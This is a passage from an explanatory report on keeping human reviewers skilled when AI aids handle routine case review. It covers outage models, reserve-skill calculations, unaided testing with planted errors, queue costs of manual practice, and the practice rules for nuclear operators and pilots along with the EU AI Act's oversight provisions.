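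The length of outages also matters, and average uptime doesn't measure it. If outages occur independently each period, the first unit of skill has a long-run benefit of 2.46 in the model, whether or not the aid is working. If the same number of failed periods come in long spells, the benefit is 4.38 during an outage and 1.98 while the aid works. Long outages therefore give the organisation more reason to retrain reviewers once an outage has started, and less reason to prepare beforehand.

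### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that can't accept 21.5% detection could set a minimum detection rate for outages. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring reviewers to always have enough skill to detect at least half of the errors without the aid. With the two weaker aids, this requirement adds no cost, because the organisation would maintain that much skill anyway. With the strongest aid, it raises the total cost of errors and upkeep by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. The middle aid's total is 1.203, so in this example using the best aid and funding practice costs much less than choosing a worse aid to maintain reviewers' skill.

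Meeting the standard on the first day of an outage may not be enough, because skill can fade further before new training helps. Suppose a team needs a skill of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods and falls short in all of them. To have 1 left after three losses, it must start with

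1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

More generally, if a team keeps a share q of its skill each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the team needs to start with 1/q^(L−1) times the required skill.

Training already under way reduces the reserve the team needs, by an amount that depends on when the training finishes. If a course will add 0.2 one period after the outage begins, the team can start with 1.15. If the course finishes two periods after the outage begins, the team needs to start with 1.235, because it has to get through those two periods without the course.

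In terms of errors found, the rule means that a team with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to detect about 60% of errors unaided today to be sure of still detecting 50% three periods later. Detecting 50% takes a K of 2.46. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives 3.37, which corresponds to detecting about 60%.

The rule is probably too cautious for many review teams, because it assumes that working through the outage does nothing to maintain skill. Reviewers who have lost their aid get plenty of practice at unaided review, though they may not find out which errors they missed. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the reserve can be smaller if this work maintains skill. Even if it doesn't, skill would hardly fade in a five-day outage, so reviewers' skill on the first day matters most.

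The rule fits staff turnover better. If a team loses a tenth of its skill to departures every quarter and replacements take a year to train, extra practice by the remaining reviewers may not make up for the loss.

A team can also accept more false alarms during an outage. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection for the team with the best aid from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no additional skill. But if 95 of every 100 cases are sound, the reviewers will also flag about 14 more sound cases per 100 reviewed, and somebody has to recheck those while the backlog is already growing. Where decisions can safely wait, or a second aid is available, the organisation may need little or no reserve of skill.

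### Testing what reviewers can still do

Asking people how much they practise is a poor substitute for a test. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US aviation regulator, describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. In the study, 80% reported that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the pilots' average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where the standard was 4.

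Gan and Gan recommend testing the same reviewers with and without the aid, on new cases with known answers. Natural errors are often too rare for this, so the tester can plant errors in already verified cases. The test must also include sound cases to measure false alarms. It should resemble the work reviewers would do during an outage. If the aid is likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, a test on familiar ones will make the team look better prepared than it is.

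Suppose a team has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and detects 50.0% of planted errors without the aid and 91.1% with it. Its d′ is 1.645 unaided and 2.993 aided. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the aid adds 6.25. Subtracting the 0.25 for basic checks from 2.71 leaves a skill of 2.46. To detect 90% of errors unaided, the team would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times what it has.

Scoring the aid alone on the same cases shows how much of its evidence the team uses. If the aid's own d′² is 6.25, the team is using all of it. If the team detected only 83% of errors with that aid, the aid would be adding about 4, and more than a third of its evidence would be wasted. This happens when the aid and the reviewers notice the same things, or when the reviewers defer to the aid and stop contributing evidence of their own. Some information is also lost when the aid gives only a yes or no. Retesting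 the aid on recent cases could reveal a silent failure before complaints arrive.

Small tests are imprecise. The usual approximation for the standard error of d′ is

SE² = H(1 − H)/(n₁h²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀f²)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases, and h and f are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). For the team in the example, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25. Adding 300 sound cases reduces it to 0.16. The extra sound cases help so much because a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate makes only about five false alarms in the first 100.

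A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can easily distinguish this team from one that detects 90% of errors unaided, but it can't measure a gradual decline. If the team stopped practising, it would lose 15% of its skill in one period. For a loss of that size to exceed the 95% margin of error, each of the two tests would need roughly 3,400 faulty and 3,400 sound cases. If five periods passed between the tests, about 200 of each would be enough. Annual tests that combine results across a team are therefore more practical than monthly tests of individuals.

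Regular tests, combined with records of each person's unaided work, can also show how quickly skill fades and how much of it practice restores. Gan and Gan suggest regressing each score on the previous score and on the practice and training since then. Random error in the earlier score would make skill seem to fade faster than it does, so they split each test in half and use one half to adjust for the error in the other.

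Another problem with a test batch full of errors is that people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Mixing planted errors into daily work avoids this but takes much longer. If 1% of cases contain a planted error, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day will take 200 working days to see 100 planted errors. These cases would also test the reviewer and the aid together unless the reviewer has to decide before seeing the aid's output.

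### What manual practice costs the queue

The most direct way to keep reviewers in practice is to give them some cases without the aid. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a manual case takes 1 hour of human time and a delegated one takes 0.85. With 0.95 arrivals per hour and everything delegated, utilisation is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. Doing 10% of cases manually raises it to

0.95 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

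The average wait rises by about 11 minutes. The same practice costs much more when the team is busier.

| Cases done manually | Utilisation at 0.95 arrivals per hour | Average wait (hours) | Utilisation at 1.1 arrivals per hour | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 17.8 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 34.6 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 5.3 | 1.02 | no limit |

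A team could limit the extra workload by scheduling more manual cases in quiet weeks and fewer in busy ones. It would also help to start before reviewers get out of practice. If a manual case came to take them an hour and a half, doing 10% of cases manually would raise utilisation from 0.81 to 0.87.

Practice also takes more of the team's time when the aid closes cases alone, because reviewers would otherwise spend no time on those cases. In the outage example, taking over six of the aid's 60 daily cases would raise the team's utilisation from 0.80 to 0.92. However, those six cases could also serve as the random check on the aid if someone compared the reviewers' decisions with the aid's afterwards.

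Workplaces already use several versions of this idea. Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings and requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These examples show that such rules are feasible, but they don't show whether the rules preserve skill. The best evidence that they do is indirect. Recent practice predicted how well pilots flew by hand, and the Japanese endoscopists who regularly worked without their aid did not get worse over three years.

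Ordinary manual cases may also contain too few errors to be good practice. In German breast screening, about 1 scan in 155 led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who read ten scans a day unaided would see a cancer about every three weeks, and might not hear about a missed one for a year or more. Letting reviewers choose their own practice cases could make this worse, since they might pick easy ones.

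### Short manual spells, planted cases and simulation

A brief return to manual work can help people notice when automation fails. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. All groups missed many of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterward, both groups that had returned to manual monitoring caught significantly more failures than participants whose routine had stayed on throughout.

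That is a large benefit for ten minutes of work, but it concerns attention rather than skill, since 40 minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to read an engine gauge. The experiment suggests that an occasional hour without the aid might make a review team more alert to its mistakes. We can't tell from it how many manual cases a radiologist would need to preserve their ability over several years.

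Airport security relies on planted cases. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was fictional, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. This gives managers a running measure of detection and screeners immediate feedback on targets they would otherwise almost never see.

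Some laboratory evidence supports planting errors for reviewers to find. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, though they also raised more false alarms. If 0.5% of real cases are faulty, planting errors in 1% of cases would triple the number of errors a reviewer sees while adding only about 1% to the workload. The planted cases have to be varied, or reviewers may learn to recognise them. They also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The team needs a reliable way to remove them afterwards, so that nobody pays a fake claim or releases deliberately broken code.

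Simulation can provide more practice without affecting the live queue. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. The meta-analysis was about learning skills, and maintaining them may be different. Simulation should suit case review particularly well, because an old scan or claim looks like a new one and its correct answer may already be known.

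People can learn to handle a practice exercise without learning to handle the real situation. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General summarises a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. What pilots had practised in training did not necessarily carry over to realistic situations. A claims team that rehearsed the same outage every January, with the same 50 old claims, might have a similar problem.

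The choice between these methods depends on which work the aid has taken over. Reviewers who still examine every case get plenty of practice at looking, so planted errors and feedback probably help them more than extra manual cases would. Reviewers whose aid closes most cases need more cases to judge, from either the live queue or an archive. No direct comparison of the methods over months or years supports a more precise recommendation. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that would help, in which teams get an aid in random order and some teams, chosen by a separate random draw, also get training. Regular unaided tests would then show whether skill falls after the aid arrives and whether the training prevents it.

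### Rules that require practice

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter to keep an active licence, which is roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a programme that lasts up to two years.

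A modern operator may spend the shifts supervising automatic systems and get little manual practice. The standard training programme provides some of that practice. Every year, operators must practise responding to events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and making large power changes under manual control. Every two years, they must practise responding to the failure of an automatic system that controls the reactor. They can use a simulator if it closely resembles their plant. A plant can use its own programme instead if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

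These rules may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed in September 2026 to allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. Its list of proposed changes doesn't mention the minimum number of shifts.

Gan and Gan suggest that review teams could copy the basic structure, with a minimum number of unaided cases, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors the team needs to detect, not on hours worked. This change is sensible because an hour of approving simple claims would do little for a reviewer's ability to spot fraud.

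The rule for airline pilots is much lighter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, which pilots can do in an approved simulator. The requirement does not cover manual flying during the rest of the flight, when pilots mostly rely on automation. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, but did not require it.

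Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way of determining how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether its advice had made any difference. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers admitted their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. Tests weren't a dependable safeguard either. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

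The FAA replied that a 2013 rule already required more manual flying in training. The auditors were not satisfied, because the agency hadn't explained how it knew the additional training would be enough. The audit is ten years old, so airlines may keep better records today. But a review team could easily repeat the mistake by encouraging people to work without the aid and never counting how often they do.

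The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. An aid for reviewing ordinary code would usually not count as high-risk.

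The Act has no equivalent of the reactor operator's quarterly shifts or annual test. Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how people should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they can work without it. A hospital could train its radiologists when it installs an aid, never test them unaided again, and still reasonably argue that it had followed both articles.
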